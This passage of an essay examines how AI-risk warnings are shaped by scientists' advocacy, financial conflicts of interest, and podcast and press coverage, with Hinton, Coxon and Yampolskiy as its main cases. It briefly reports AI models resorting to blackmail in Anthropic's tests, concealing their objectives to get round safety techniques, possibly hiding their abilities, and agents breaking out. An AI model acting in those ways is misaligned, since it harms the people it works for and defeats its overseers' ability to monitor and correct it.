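The people who speak publicly may therefore not represent the views of researchers as a whole. The famous old men who dominate the debate risk the least by taking part. Junior researchers who stay silent may disagree with the warnings, agree but be afraid to say so, or simply lack the time. A young researcher in an AI safety group who came to think the danger exaggerated might find it just as awkward to speak up.

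### The cost of silence

The argument for abstaining also depends on the premise that the trust a scientist keeps by abstaining is worth more than anything her advocacy could achieve. The climate scientist James Hansen attacked this belief in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). He had testified in a lawsuit that car makers brought over California's emissions limits, and their lawyer challenged him to name a glaciologist who agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. He couldn't name one on the spot, although he knew that several were very worried.

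Hansen thought the specialists' caution came partly from their incentives. A scientist who raises a false alarm damages her reputation, while one who plays down a real danger rarely suffers for it, because others see her as careful. If everyone responds to these incentives, the public hears a more reassuring account than the specialists give one another. Ice sheets respond slowly to warming at first and then can't be stopped, so by the time the evidence satisfied everyone, it might be too late to act on it. He suggested scientific leaders should meet, hear the evidence and promptly issue a report in plain language.

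Events since then have partly supported him. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres this century, leaving out the possible effect of faster ice flow, which nobody could yet calculate. Those figures were too low, and its 2021 assessment raised the likely range to between 28 centimetres and about one metre, without ruling out more.

But scientists who overcome their reticence can also give figures that are too high. In an illustration by Hansen, the ice sheets added one centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and the amount doubled every decade, for a total of about five metres this century. The sum is correct (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, for nine decades, makes 511 centimetres), but it is about five times the top of the likely range in 2021.

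Hansen's point about incentives fits AI fairly well. Bengio has admitted that he understood Russell's argument for years without acting on it, and a false alarm about human extinction would be more embarrassing than one about ice. The harm would be similarly irreversible if the fourth step of the argument for AI risk is right. But Hansen wanted specialists who could measure the ice to say in public what their data had led them to fear in private, and AI researchers who speak out about extinction have much less data to report.

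A rule against public advocacy would also silence mainly the scientists who worry about overstating their case, because the others would ignore it. Television producers would still need guests, so the public would hear an even larger share of its warnings and reassurances from the people with the fewest doubts.

So the argument that researchers should abstain from advocacy fails. They don't always lose trust by advocating or reliably keep it by staying silent, and when a danger is real, their silence may do more harm than a loss of trust would. The remaining advice is that researchers who advocate should ask for things that follow from their research, say which part of their case is science and which is a choice, and stay out of party politics. Hinton followed most of this advice in 2023 but less of it by the autumn of 2026.

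### Hinton's duty and his remarks about Trump

In the documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which opened at the Tribeca Festival in June 2026, Hinton says that his "main mission now is to warn people" about the dangers of AI, according to TheWrap's review. His remark about his duty as a spokesman comes from the same film. He must use his reputation to the full in the Romanian translation by Știrile ProTV, but risk all of it in the Greek translation by iefimerida.

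The two translations describe different attitudes. A person can use a reputation to the full without reducing it, but someone who stakes everything accepts that he may lose it all. The second attitude makes sense for a man of 78 who expects the next few years to decide the matter, because he will have little other use for his reputation.

In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview on the Nobel Prize website, Hinton said he hoped the prize would make him "more credible" when he says that language models really understand what they are saying, a claim that at least falls within his own field.

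His demands have since moved towards policy. When an interviewer asked him about regulation in 2023, he said he was "just a scientist who suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us" and had no solutions. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) introduces him as joining the call to slow AI down. According to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, in November 2026 he asked for a regulator, like the American Food and Drug Administration, that would make companies give "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He also backs a plan for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and common international standards, which Știrile ProTV says has the support of Finland's president and 32 other countries.

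Asking for a regulator makes him an issue advocate, and there is nothing wrong with that. He still tells politicians that he isn't a policy expert, so they can weigh his suggestions with that in mind.

His remarks about the president are harder to defend. In the *Guardian* interview of 13 October 2026, he called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" and said Trump understands "almost nothing" about AI, as Constantin reports. Trump had begun to call AI "superintelligence" and wanted AI companies to regulate themselves.

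Hinton spoke with authority when he explained that "superintelligence" has had a clear meaning for at least 20 years, and that "you can't make it smarter than people just by calling it smarter than people", as Common Dreams quotes him. On self-regulation, he asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets. That is a good comparison, and anyone can assess it. He also insulted Trump. A New York jury did convict Trump of 34 felonies in 2024, but Hinton has no special knowledge of corruption, isn't a doctor and hasn't examined the president.

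There are some arguments for Hinton's bluntness. Trump opposes the rules that Hinton thinks necessary, so a warning that never criticised Trump would leave out a large part of the problem. Hinton has also never pretended to be neutral. IOL's *Profile* (2024) describes him as a self-professed socialist who was unwilling to take research money from the US military. By Pielke's standard, open partisanship is better than hidden partisanship. Hinton criticises other powerful people too, and has accused Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of understanding the risks and not caring.

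The tobacco comparison makes the case better than Hinton's insult to Trump does, and Zhang's experiment suggests that the insult may make Trump's supporters less willing to listen. Trump supporters in the experiment turned away from vaccine information because the journal that offered it had endorsed another candidate, even though its editorial gave reasons. Nobody has tested the effect of Hinton's remark, but an insult from a scientist is unlikely to offend them less than that endorsement did. People who already dislike Trump will enjoy the insult, but it gives them no new reason to fear AI.

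It offends the people Hinton most needs to persuade. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a law on AI would normally require support from both parties. Senator John Kennedy was the only Republican who came to hear Hinton in September, and other Republicans who would rather stay away now have an easy excuse.

Hinton may think that Trump's side cannot be persuaded. When the *Guardian* asked him in November whom a serious AI accident might bring to their senses, he answered "world leaders, except Trump", according to Știrile ProTV. But the Trump administration has made a small concession on the kind of independent testing that Hinton wants. CNA reports that on 11 October, two days before the insult appeared, the administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing.

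Hinton can choose to risk his own reputation, but his remark also affects the other signatories of the containment letter, who had not agreed to share that risk. The letter came out on the same day as the interview, and Constantin covered both in one article. About 400 scientists had signed the letter, which made a technical request that a Republican could easily support. Some readers will have read about it alongside an insult to the president they voted for.

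None of this changes what Hinton knows. The insult is no reason for a Trump supporter to reject his account of how neural networks learn, or for an opponent of Trump to find it more convincing. The supporter has better grounds for caution about Hinton's views on regulation, since his opinion of the president could easily influence them.

The regulator he wants would depend on this kind of trust. He argues for it with the example of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, mostly in Europe. Few American children were affected, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and refused to approve the drug without it. She was a science arbiter with the legal power to keep a drug off the market. An FDA for AI would need many people like her, and most of them would have to come from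 the community of researchers that now signs the letters. If half the country sees those researchers as political opponents, it will see their refusals as political too.

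## Money, employers and the charge of hype

Frances Kelsey was able to resist the company that wanted to sell thalidomide in America partly because it didn't pay her. By contrast, many of the people who know most about advanced AI draw a salary from an AI company, own shares in one, or live on grants from people who do. Since 2023, critics have cited these financial ties as a reason to doubt the warnings, but they are also a reason to doubt some of the reassurances.

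### What a conflict of interest is

The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined a conflict of interest in a 2009 report on medical research as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. This definition is widely used. For a scientist talking about AI risk, the primary interest is telling the public the truth. Secondary interests include money, a career, loyalty to friends and the wish to have been right.

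On this definition a person can have a conflict of interest without being biased. A judge whose sister is suing somebody has to give up the case even if she would have decided it fairly, because nobody else could tell. Bias is an effect on what a person concludes, and it often shows up only in averages. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers were about a third more likely than others to reach conclusions that favoured the product, though that doesn't show that any particular study was wrong. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for claims about AI risk, so listeners can find out who has an interest but usually can't tell whether it has affected that person's conclusions.

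### Who gains from what

Company staff have the most obvious financial interest. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about 1.3 trillion dollars, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that the listing made multimillionaires of most former colleagues of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in protest two months earlier. Owning such shares gives researchers a reason to make AI sound powerful, but also to keep quiet about their employer's failures.

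Some leading sceptics have as much at stake. If governments slowed AI down, AI companies would buy fewer chips from Nvidia, which Jensen Huang runs. He resigned in November 2026, for reasons unconnected with AI risk, and the board took him back within 11 days. The shares then rose by as much as 30 percent, according to Entrepreneur's *Jensen Huang Is Back as Nvidia CEO Just 11 Days After Resigning*. Huang owns between 3 and 4 percent of the company, so a rise like that is worth tens of billions of dollars to him.

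Yann LeCun worked for Meta for 12 years while holding a chair at New York University. He left at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company that raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to build AI that works differently from today's language models. He stands to gain if investors decide language models are a dead end, and to lose if fear of superintelligence leads governments to restrict research like his. Andrew Ng runs an investment fund for AI start-ups and joined Amazon's board in 2024.

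Joint posts like LeCun's are common at the top of the field, and many professors without one still take company money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received support from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. They also reported that industry worldwide spent over 340 billion dollars on AI in 2021, while American government agencies outside defence allocated 1.5 billion. By 2024, companies were producing nearly 90 percent of notable AI models, according to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025. A professor who needs a company's money or computers has a reason not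 to offend it, which would tend to make academics say less about any dangers they see in AI.

AI safety groups have the opposite problem, because they would lose their funding if their donors decided that the danger was small. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million in funding for technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies on money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, recommended about $34 million in grants that year, mostly for AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.

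These sums are tiny compared with what the companies spend, but they make up most of the funding for many safety groups. Two of the donors also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz has reportedly since moved his shares into a non-profit. Part of the money for research into the dangers of AI therefore depends on the success of a company that builds it.

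Authors and speakers earn money from attention. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be harder to sell under a title that reflected a 10 percent risk, and few conference organisers pay speakers to express uncertainty. Sceptics also sell books with striking titles, such as *AI Snake Oil* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Royalties and fees are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how much anyone on either side makes.

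### "Doomsaying is great marketing"

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in Undark in 2023 why the people who build AI and profit from it were leading the call to fear it. The heads of the leading AI companies had just signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Calo also complained that talk of extinction cost them less than dealing with present harms. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff said the signatories were bluffing, in effect shouting "hold me back!"

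More recent critics have focused on regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. A month later LeCun made a similar accusation to a US senator about the company's report of an AI-run cyberattack. By September 2026 the charge was familiar enough that Coxon denied it in his resignation post: "This is not a marketing stunt."

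With both versions combined, the argument runs:

1. Warnings of extinction make people think that AI is immensely powerful.
2. That belief makes customers and investors spend more on AI, or leads governments to write rules that favour the biggest companies.
3. The people who give the warnings profit from this.
4. They give the warnings because they profit.

So the warnings are no evidence of danger.

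Calo begins by suggesting, plausibly, that a business or school that hears AI could end the world will worry about being left behind, and that a government will worry about China developing such AI first.

There was little evidence for or against the next premise in 2023, and by late 2026 the evidence was mixed. Investors bought Anthropic's shares within a month of reading that its products might threaten humanity, so the warning can't have put them off much. But they also had a simpler reason to buy, since the company took in 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Fear is also not very good advertising if it leads legislators to discuss a ban. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that within about two days of Coxon's post Senator Ted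 Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a Labour MP in Britain had proposed banning some AI development. Sam Altman ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026).

The claim that people warn about AI for profit fits executives well and professors such as Stuart Russell much less well. It doesn't fit Norbert Wiener at all, because he warned in 1960, when there were no AI companies to promote.

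The weakest part of the hype charge is the inference that people warn about AI because they profit from doing so, and the 2023 critics mostly didn't make it. Calo thought most of the signatories were genuinely concerned, and Rushkoff told Popular Science that most of them meant well. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits, as when a roofer correctly tells a homeowner that her roof leaks.

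The marketing argument offers an explanation for why executives warn about AI while they build it, which puzzles many people. Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). When he gave the higher figure in September 2025, however, he said only that things might go "really, really badly", according to Windows Central. A critic can say that nobody who believed the risk of extinction was this high would run an AI company, so Amodei can't believe it. Amodei's defenders answer that somebody less careful would build the same thing if Anthropic stopped.

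Self-interest probably explains the belief that the work should continue despite the danger better than it explains the warning. A large salary gives a person very little reason to believe that her work may kill everyone, but a strong reason to believe that she should continue it anyway. Listeners should therefore be more suspicious when an executive says his company has to stay in the race than when he says the race is dangerous.

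### Motives, arguments and testimony

Even if every warning came from greed, the warnings could still be true, because a person's motive doesn't affect whether his argument is valid. When Anthropic reported that models had resorted to blackmail in its tests, it also published the code, so even a sceptic who would profit from the opposite result could run the tests himself. Whether Huang is right about radiologists likewise depends on how many of them hospitals employ, not on his shares in Nvidia.

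A speaker's motive matters when he asks people to take his word for something. Outsiders can't check Coxon's claim that senior people in AI are more frightened in private than they sound in public, or Huang's confidence that companies can prevent every future break-in, so they need to know what each man would gain from being believed. For the same reason, a statement against the speaker's own interest deserves extra trust. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements but make an exception for some of this kind. Constantin reports that Huang told Ezra Klein AI laboratories that lack control of their products shouldn't release them. Those laboratories are his customers, so this remark is better evidence of what he thinks than his "0%".

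### What people gave up

The marketing argument is weakest for people who lost money or position by speaking out. Their losses vary widely.

| | Left | Gave up | Kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | A salary, at 75 | Freedom to speak, a stake in the AI company Cohere |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Shares, as he then expected | The shares, after OpenAI changed its policy |
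| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | His post as chief scientist | His own AI company, worth 32 billion dollars a year later |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | His post as a head of safety research | A similar post at Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Shares two months from becoming his | Shares in OpenAI, whose value he has promised to give away |

Hinton's wish to leave Google before speaking freely weakens the argument that such warnings are marketing, since a company that profited from talk of doom would have wanted him to do it while he worked there. But leaving cost him little, because Google had already paid 44 million dollars for his start-up. He said at the time that he would keep his investment in Cohere, which builds language models, so any financial interest he has should make him more optimistic about AI in public.

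Kokotajlo risked far more. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and therefore expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sutskever's and Leike's departures show that leaving a company over safety isn't always a sacrifice, because a rival or an investor may pay well for someone with that reputation.

News outlets have often misreported Coxon's case. He is a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs huge amounts of data. HotHardware's headline, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, conflates two people. Coxon wasn't a safety researcher, and the ten-year period comes from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posted his estimate of more than 10 percent in reply. Coxon gave no percentage. His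 claim was about the beliefs of AI's builders, who he wrote "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints a long extract, in Turkish, from his post. He writes that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand the risks but think they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. He calls this an arrogant gamble that a private company shouldn't take. He is hopeful about agreements between American companies to control the pace, which he thinks the Hugging Face break-in made easier to reach. He called the companies' safety work inadequate but not fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which makes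 him more believable even though it weakens his story.

He also told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff receive their first shares after six, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His sacrifice in September was real but partial, because he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November he called them "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard.

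Coxon is very unlikely to have resigned to become famous, because nobody could have counted on his post getting over 100 million views within days. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a similar warning in February 2026, about a million people saw his post, according to Lichtenberg.

### What a sacrifice proves

Giving up money is good evidence that a person means what he says, because most people who didn't mean it would keep the money. It helps to work out how much this adds. Suppose a listener sees a 30 percent chance that an insider's warning is only an advertisement, which he would issue 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real. If he is sincere, he gives the warning 60 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. The warning should then multiply the listener's odds that the danger is real by

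(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2)

which is about 1.7. If a sacrifice convinces her that he is sincere, the factor rises to 0.6 / 0.2, or 3. Someone who began at 10 percent would move to about 16 percent without the sacrifice and to 25 percent with it.

A bigger sacrifice can't raise the factor above 3, because that number depends on how well sincere insiders can recognise danger. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their possessions because they expected the world to end that October. Their sacrifice was strong evidence that they were sincere, but their prediction was still wrong.

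Coxon's resignation is therefore strong evidence about what some insiders believe. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher and former colleague, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The resignation is much weaker evidence about the danger, and Gizmodo reports that Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets. He knows from his own work how fast the models are improving, which bears on the first step of the argument for AI risk. But he is mostly passing on what other people in the companies think about whether anyone can control the models.

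### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus has 93 pages on risks out of 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section is nearly 70,000 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's.

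The length of the list means little. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they go public. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger that a company left out, so its lawyers include every one they can think of. Anthropic would have had a reason to mention extinction even if none of its managers believed in the danger and the company preferred not to draw attention to it.

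The specific disclosures are more informative. Nolan reports that Anthropic said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure whether they are safe. It also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The facts it disclosed reflect badly on it, and a company that misstates present facts to investors risks a lawsuit.

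The prospectus also contains some marketing. The founders told prospective shareholders that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI "and avoid its dangers". The marketing argument is most convincing here, because a frightening technology makes a careful supplier more attractive. But seven weeks earlier Hubinger had written publicly that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", an admission that a company trying to profit from fear of AI wouldn't make.

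### What a listener can ask for

Disclosing a financial interest helps less than people tend to assume. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about 16 dollars on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were too high suggested about 20 dollars, and about 24 if they knew that the volunteers had been told about the payment. The volunteers allowed for the bias, but not enough. Perhaps the advisers felt that the warning gave them permission to exaggerate.

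Listeners still do better knowing about an interest than guessing at it. Leading medical journals ask authors to declare relevant financial ties from the previous three years. Podcast hosts could ask their guests for something similar, and it would take less than a minute:

- who employs the guest, and who did in the past three years
- any shares or options in AI or chip companies, including those he will receive only if he stays
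- who pays for his laboratory or non-profit
- any book, fee or start-up that depends on the subject
- any agreement that stops him criticising a former employer.

Hosts are least likely to think of the last item, though it may matter most. Until Kokotajlo and others objected in 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or even to mention the agreement. That spring, people could easily have been reassured by how few former employees were complaining.

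## Podcasts and interviews: which arguments get through

Between 2024 and 2026, Roman Yampolskiy gave long interviews to Lex Fridman, Joe Rogan, Steven Bartlett of The Diary of a CEO and Nate Hagens. Some of the people he reaches this way see only a clip or a news article about the interview, and at each stage somebody else decides what to keep. Readers can follow his argument from the conversations to the headlines.

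### How hosts choose and introduce a guest

Fridman, a computer scientist who became a podcaster, says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* that the engineers he talks to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 1 to 20 percent, and that it's also important to hear from people who put it much higher. He invited Yampolskiy partly because of his unusually high estimate. That is a reasonable way to choose a guest, and listeners at least learned that most of these engineers disagree with him. But a host who looks for striking opinions will give rare ones as much time as common ones.

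Hagens had other reasons. On The Great Simplification, he mentions a mutual friend and says many of his listeners will already have heard Yampolskiy on other podcasts. Earlier appearances work as a kind of credential, though they show only that other hosts thought him worth booking.

The introductions also inflate credentials as they repeat them. Yampolskiy told Fridman that a paper he wrote in 2011 "kind of coins the term AI safety". The episode description for The Diary Of CEO's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2025) omits "kind of" and gives the date as 2010. It also credits him with over 100 papers on the dangers of AI, whereas Hagens says a similar total covers AI safety, digital forensics and cybersecurity. Hagens's version is more believable because Yampolskiy worked on biometrics and bot detection before he turned to advanced AI.

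Hagens exaggerated in a different way when he called his guest, Yampolskiy, "the actual originator of that field". He overlooked both Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and the computer scientists who had published on the subject long before 2011. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni wrote a paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, on how to stop software agents from doing harm. For example, an agent told to free up disk space shouldn't destroy files its owner needs. Etzioni now plays down the danger. John Fox and Subrata Das published a book in 2000 on using AI safely in hazardous settings such as medicine. Yampolskiy was an early specialist in controlling superintelligence, which is a good enough reason to interview him.

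The qualifications can disappear without any of these hosts lying, because one person shortens a biography and the next copies the short version. Hosts mostly don't compare the guest with other specialists, which would help listeners more than a count of papers.

### The number and the date

Fridman first asked how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilisation. Yampolskiy asked what period he meant, then answered without giving a percentage. He said Fridman was really asking whether people could write the most complex software ever made, on the first try, with no bugs for a hundred years or more. The figure of "99.99 and many more nines" comes from Fridman's introduction.

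Rogan also supplied the number himself. In Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*, he tells Yampolskiy "yours is like 99.9 percent", and Yampolskiy replies that this is another way of saying nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Hagens did this too a year later and got much the same answer. In all three interviews, the host stated the percentage and the guest restated it as a claim about control. The percentage is easier to remember and lets listeners compare Yampolskiy with other guests, but it leaves out the condition that somebody has to build a superintelligence first.

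Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent figure also doesn't specify which disaster he means. Fridman used "destroy human civilization" and "killing all humans" interchangeably, though he later pointed out that most bad outcomes wouldn't involve death. People might live like animals in a zoo, safe but with no say in anything. Yampolskiy agreed that this was possible and added what he calls ikigai risk, after the Japanese word for a reason to live. Machines might do everything better than people and leave them nothing useful to contribute. Nobody asked him how he would divide the 99.99 percent among these outcomes.

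Hosts also want a date. Hagens asked for the odds that somebody would build a general superintelligence, and Yampolskiy said he thought the companies would "get there probably next year". When Hagens asked ten minutes later whether he really meant 2027, Yampolskiy said only that AI might begin to improve itself around then. Someone who heard only the first answer would come away with a much bolder forecast.

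### What two hours allow

The Fridman interview, published on 2 June 2024, lasts two hours and 23 minutes. That gave Yampolskiy time to argue that any program that checks an AI would need checking too, and that more effort brings the system closer to perfect reliability without reaching it. He imagined a machine that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. That comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, so even if each had a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being wrong, the machine would probably make about three mistakes.

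A long interview also lets a host object. Fridman couldn't see how AI would go from helping people write emails to ending civilisation without showing warning signs. Yampolskiy replied that developers discover what a model can do only after training it. If they train one for nine months, it might become dangerous in the second month, long before anyone tests it. Fridman answered that each model gives engineers a good idea of what the next will be like. Yampolskiy said he would accept this if they could list all of a model's abilities correctly before training it. The exchange showed that they disagreed about how well people can predict the next model from the last one. Researchers can study that question, and a listener could come away with it without accepting either man's conclusion.

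They also disagreed about accidents. Fridman expected a frightening but limited accident to make regulators and engineers act. Yampolskiy thinks small accidents work like vaccines: once people see that they have survived one, they carry on. In 2026 he complained to Hagens that the Hugging Face break-in hadn't scared people into stopping, which fits his theory. But he also noted that at least two laboratories had paused their most advanced work for a couple of weeks.

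Fridman read out a post by Yann LeCun, who argues that people design AI and therefore control its risks, and asked Yampolskiy to make the case that LeCun is right. "I cannot make a case that he's right," Yampolskiy said. Fridman then made the case himself, arguing that publishing models openly while they are still weak lets many people study how they go wrong. He later explained that many of his disagreements were just "playing Devil's Advocate".

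Fridman's objections got Yampolskiy to state his position more carefully. Yampolskiy said he could accept a timetable of decades instead of years. He also said that a pause should last until engineers can do certain things, such as explain and predict a system's behaviour. Development could go ahead if Fridman was right that they can learn to do this. Yampolskiy expected the pause to be permanent because he thinks they can't. On The Great Simplification, where nobody pressed him, he said simply that a pause isn't enough and the ban has to be permanent.

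Hagens, who describes himself as "a natural scientist, not a computer scientist", challenged his guest mainly on the subject he knows. When Yampolskiy said AI would push companies towards green energy, Hagens asked whether solar power from space would produce enough energy to justify the energy and materials it needs. But he accepted the claim that "every single report" on AI models shows them failing all their safety tests. That is false, because developers' reports also list tests their models passed. Yampolskiy also spoke of "thousands of agents" breaking out over four months, and Hagens went on to imagine 10,000 of them. *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Huo, 2026) puts the number at over 1,000. An opposing expert would probably have caught the first mistake, and a well-prepared journalist could have caught both.

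### Openings and clips

Many podcasts open with an extract from the conversation, which is the part most likely to reach people who stop listening early. The Great Simplification opens with 38 seconds of Yampolskiy. The editors assembled them from four passages, about 25, 6, 15 and 52 minutes into the interview, but they sound like one continuous statement. In the last passage he says, "Develop your tools, God bless you, but don't build gods," and the opening leaves out the part about tools. He still says in the opening that he likes technology and science, so the cut doesn't reverse his meaning, but it removes his statement of what he would allow.

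Fridman's opening changes the argument more. It starts with Yampolskiy saying that he sees no good long-term outcome from general superintelligence, then goes straight to his list of risks, from extinction to life in a zoo. In the interview, he gives the list first and reaches that conclusion 12 minutes later, based on the security argument that defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The opening leaves out this argument, so listeners don't hear why Yampolskiy thinks people couldn't prevent these outcomes.

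### Titles and press reports

Bartlett's team published his interview with Yampolskiy under a title that includes "The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030" and "Proof We're Living In a Simulation!" They put the danger of AI ending humanity in the description. In May 2026 they reissued 37 of the original 90 minutes as The Diary Of CEO's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026), again with jobs as the subject. They worded the new title more cautiously, as a question about whether AI will "Really Take All Jobs". By comparison, Yampolskiy's main answer about unemployment in the Fridman interview takes just over a minute.

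Jobs are a good subject for a title because nearly everyone has a job or wants one. Five days after the original episode, Fortune (2025) reported Yampolskiy's prediction that AI and humanoid robots would replace 99 percent of work within five years. Its summary leaves out his distinction between what machines will be able to do and how soon employers will use them. It adds, as a consolation, that people would have 60 to 80 hours a week freed up. This can't be right for most of them, because the average American in full-time work does a little over 40 hours. People tend to repeat a specific number even when a moment's thought would show that something is wrong with it.

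Gizmodo's article on Rogan's interview with Yampolskiy keeps more of the argument about control. It reports that an AI might gradually make itself indispensable until people had surrendered control "without ever voting on it". It also includes Yampolskiy's comparison with squirrels, which couldn't work out how to control people however many acorns they had. But it gives most prominence to an idea Rogan raised, that AI may already be hiding its abilities. Yampolskiy replied that nobody would know, and that some people think it is happening.

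One of the article's headings is *AI "Is Going to Kill Us"*. Yampolskiy said those words to Rogan when describing what he thought the heads of AI companies believed: "All of them are on the record the same." The article says leading figures "quietly believe" this, which is nearly the opposite of being on the record. Yampolskiy's claim is also wrong, because LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had publicly put the risk below that of an asteroid. The article quotes no other expert and presents Yampolskiy as credible by mentioning his doctorate and his decade of research.

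| What Yampolskiy argues | In the long interviews | In titles and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can control a superintelligence for ever | His main subject with Fridman and Hagens | One line in Gizmodo, explaining the 99.9 percent |
| Any program that checks an AI would need checking too | Several minutes with Fridman | In none of the titles, nor in Gizmodo |
| Systems built for one task could supply most of the benefits | With both Fridman and Hagens | In none of the titles, nor in Gizmodo |
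| An AI may behave well until it has power | Several exchanges with Fridman | Gizmodo's main point, as AI hiding its abilities |
| AI will take almost all jobs | A short answer to Fridman | Bartlett's title, the reissued extract and Fortune |
| People may be living in a simulation | Several minutes with Fridman | "Proof" in Bartlett's title |

Coverage conveys his predictions much better than his reasons for them, and it makes his remedy sound milder. Gizmodo says that he is known for advocating "serious oversight and international cooperation", but he told Fridman that the only way to win is not to play. So a reader of the article learns of a frightening danger and a moderate response, but not that he thinks the world could give up superintelligence and still cure diseases with narrower systems.

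### The next booking

Once a guest has done well on one show, others have good reason to invite him, because he speaks fluently, his estimate of the risk is well known, and the host can prepare by listening to his earlier interviews. The Diary of a CEO hosted Geoffrey Hinton in June 2025, Yampolskiy in September, and Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio in December. A regular listener would have heard four scientists agree that the danger is serious and could easily take this for the opinion of the field, although the show's team had chosen all four.

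Yampolskiy has since started his own podcast, where he chooses the guests. He told Hagens that he uses it to talk to the world's smartest people.

### When the host believes in the danger

On *Doom Debates*, it is the host, Liron Shapira, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and he often invites guests who disagree. He introduced one of them, Moshe Vardi, as grandly as any host introduced Yampolskiy, but he mistakenly called Vardi a former editor-in-chief "of the ACM", which is a professional society. Vardi edited its magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, and the episode's web page gives his title correctly.

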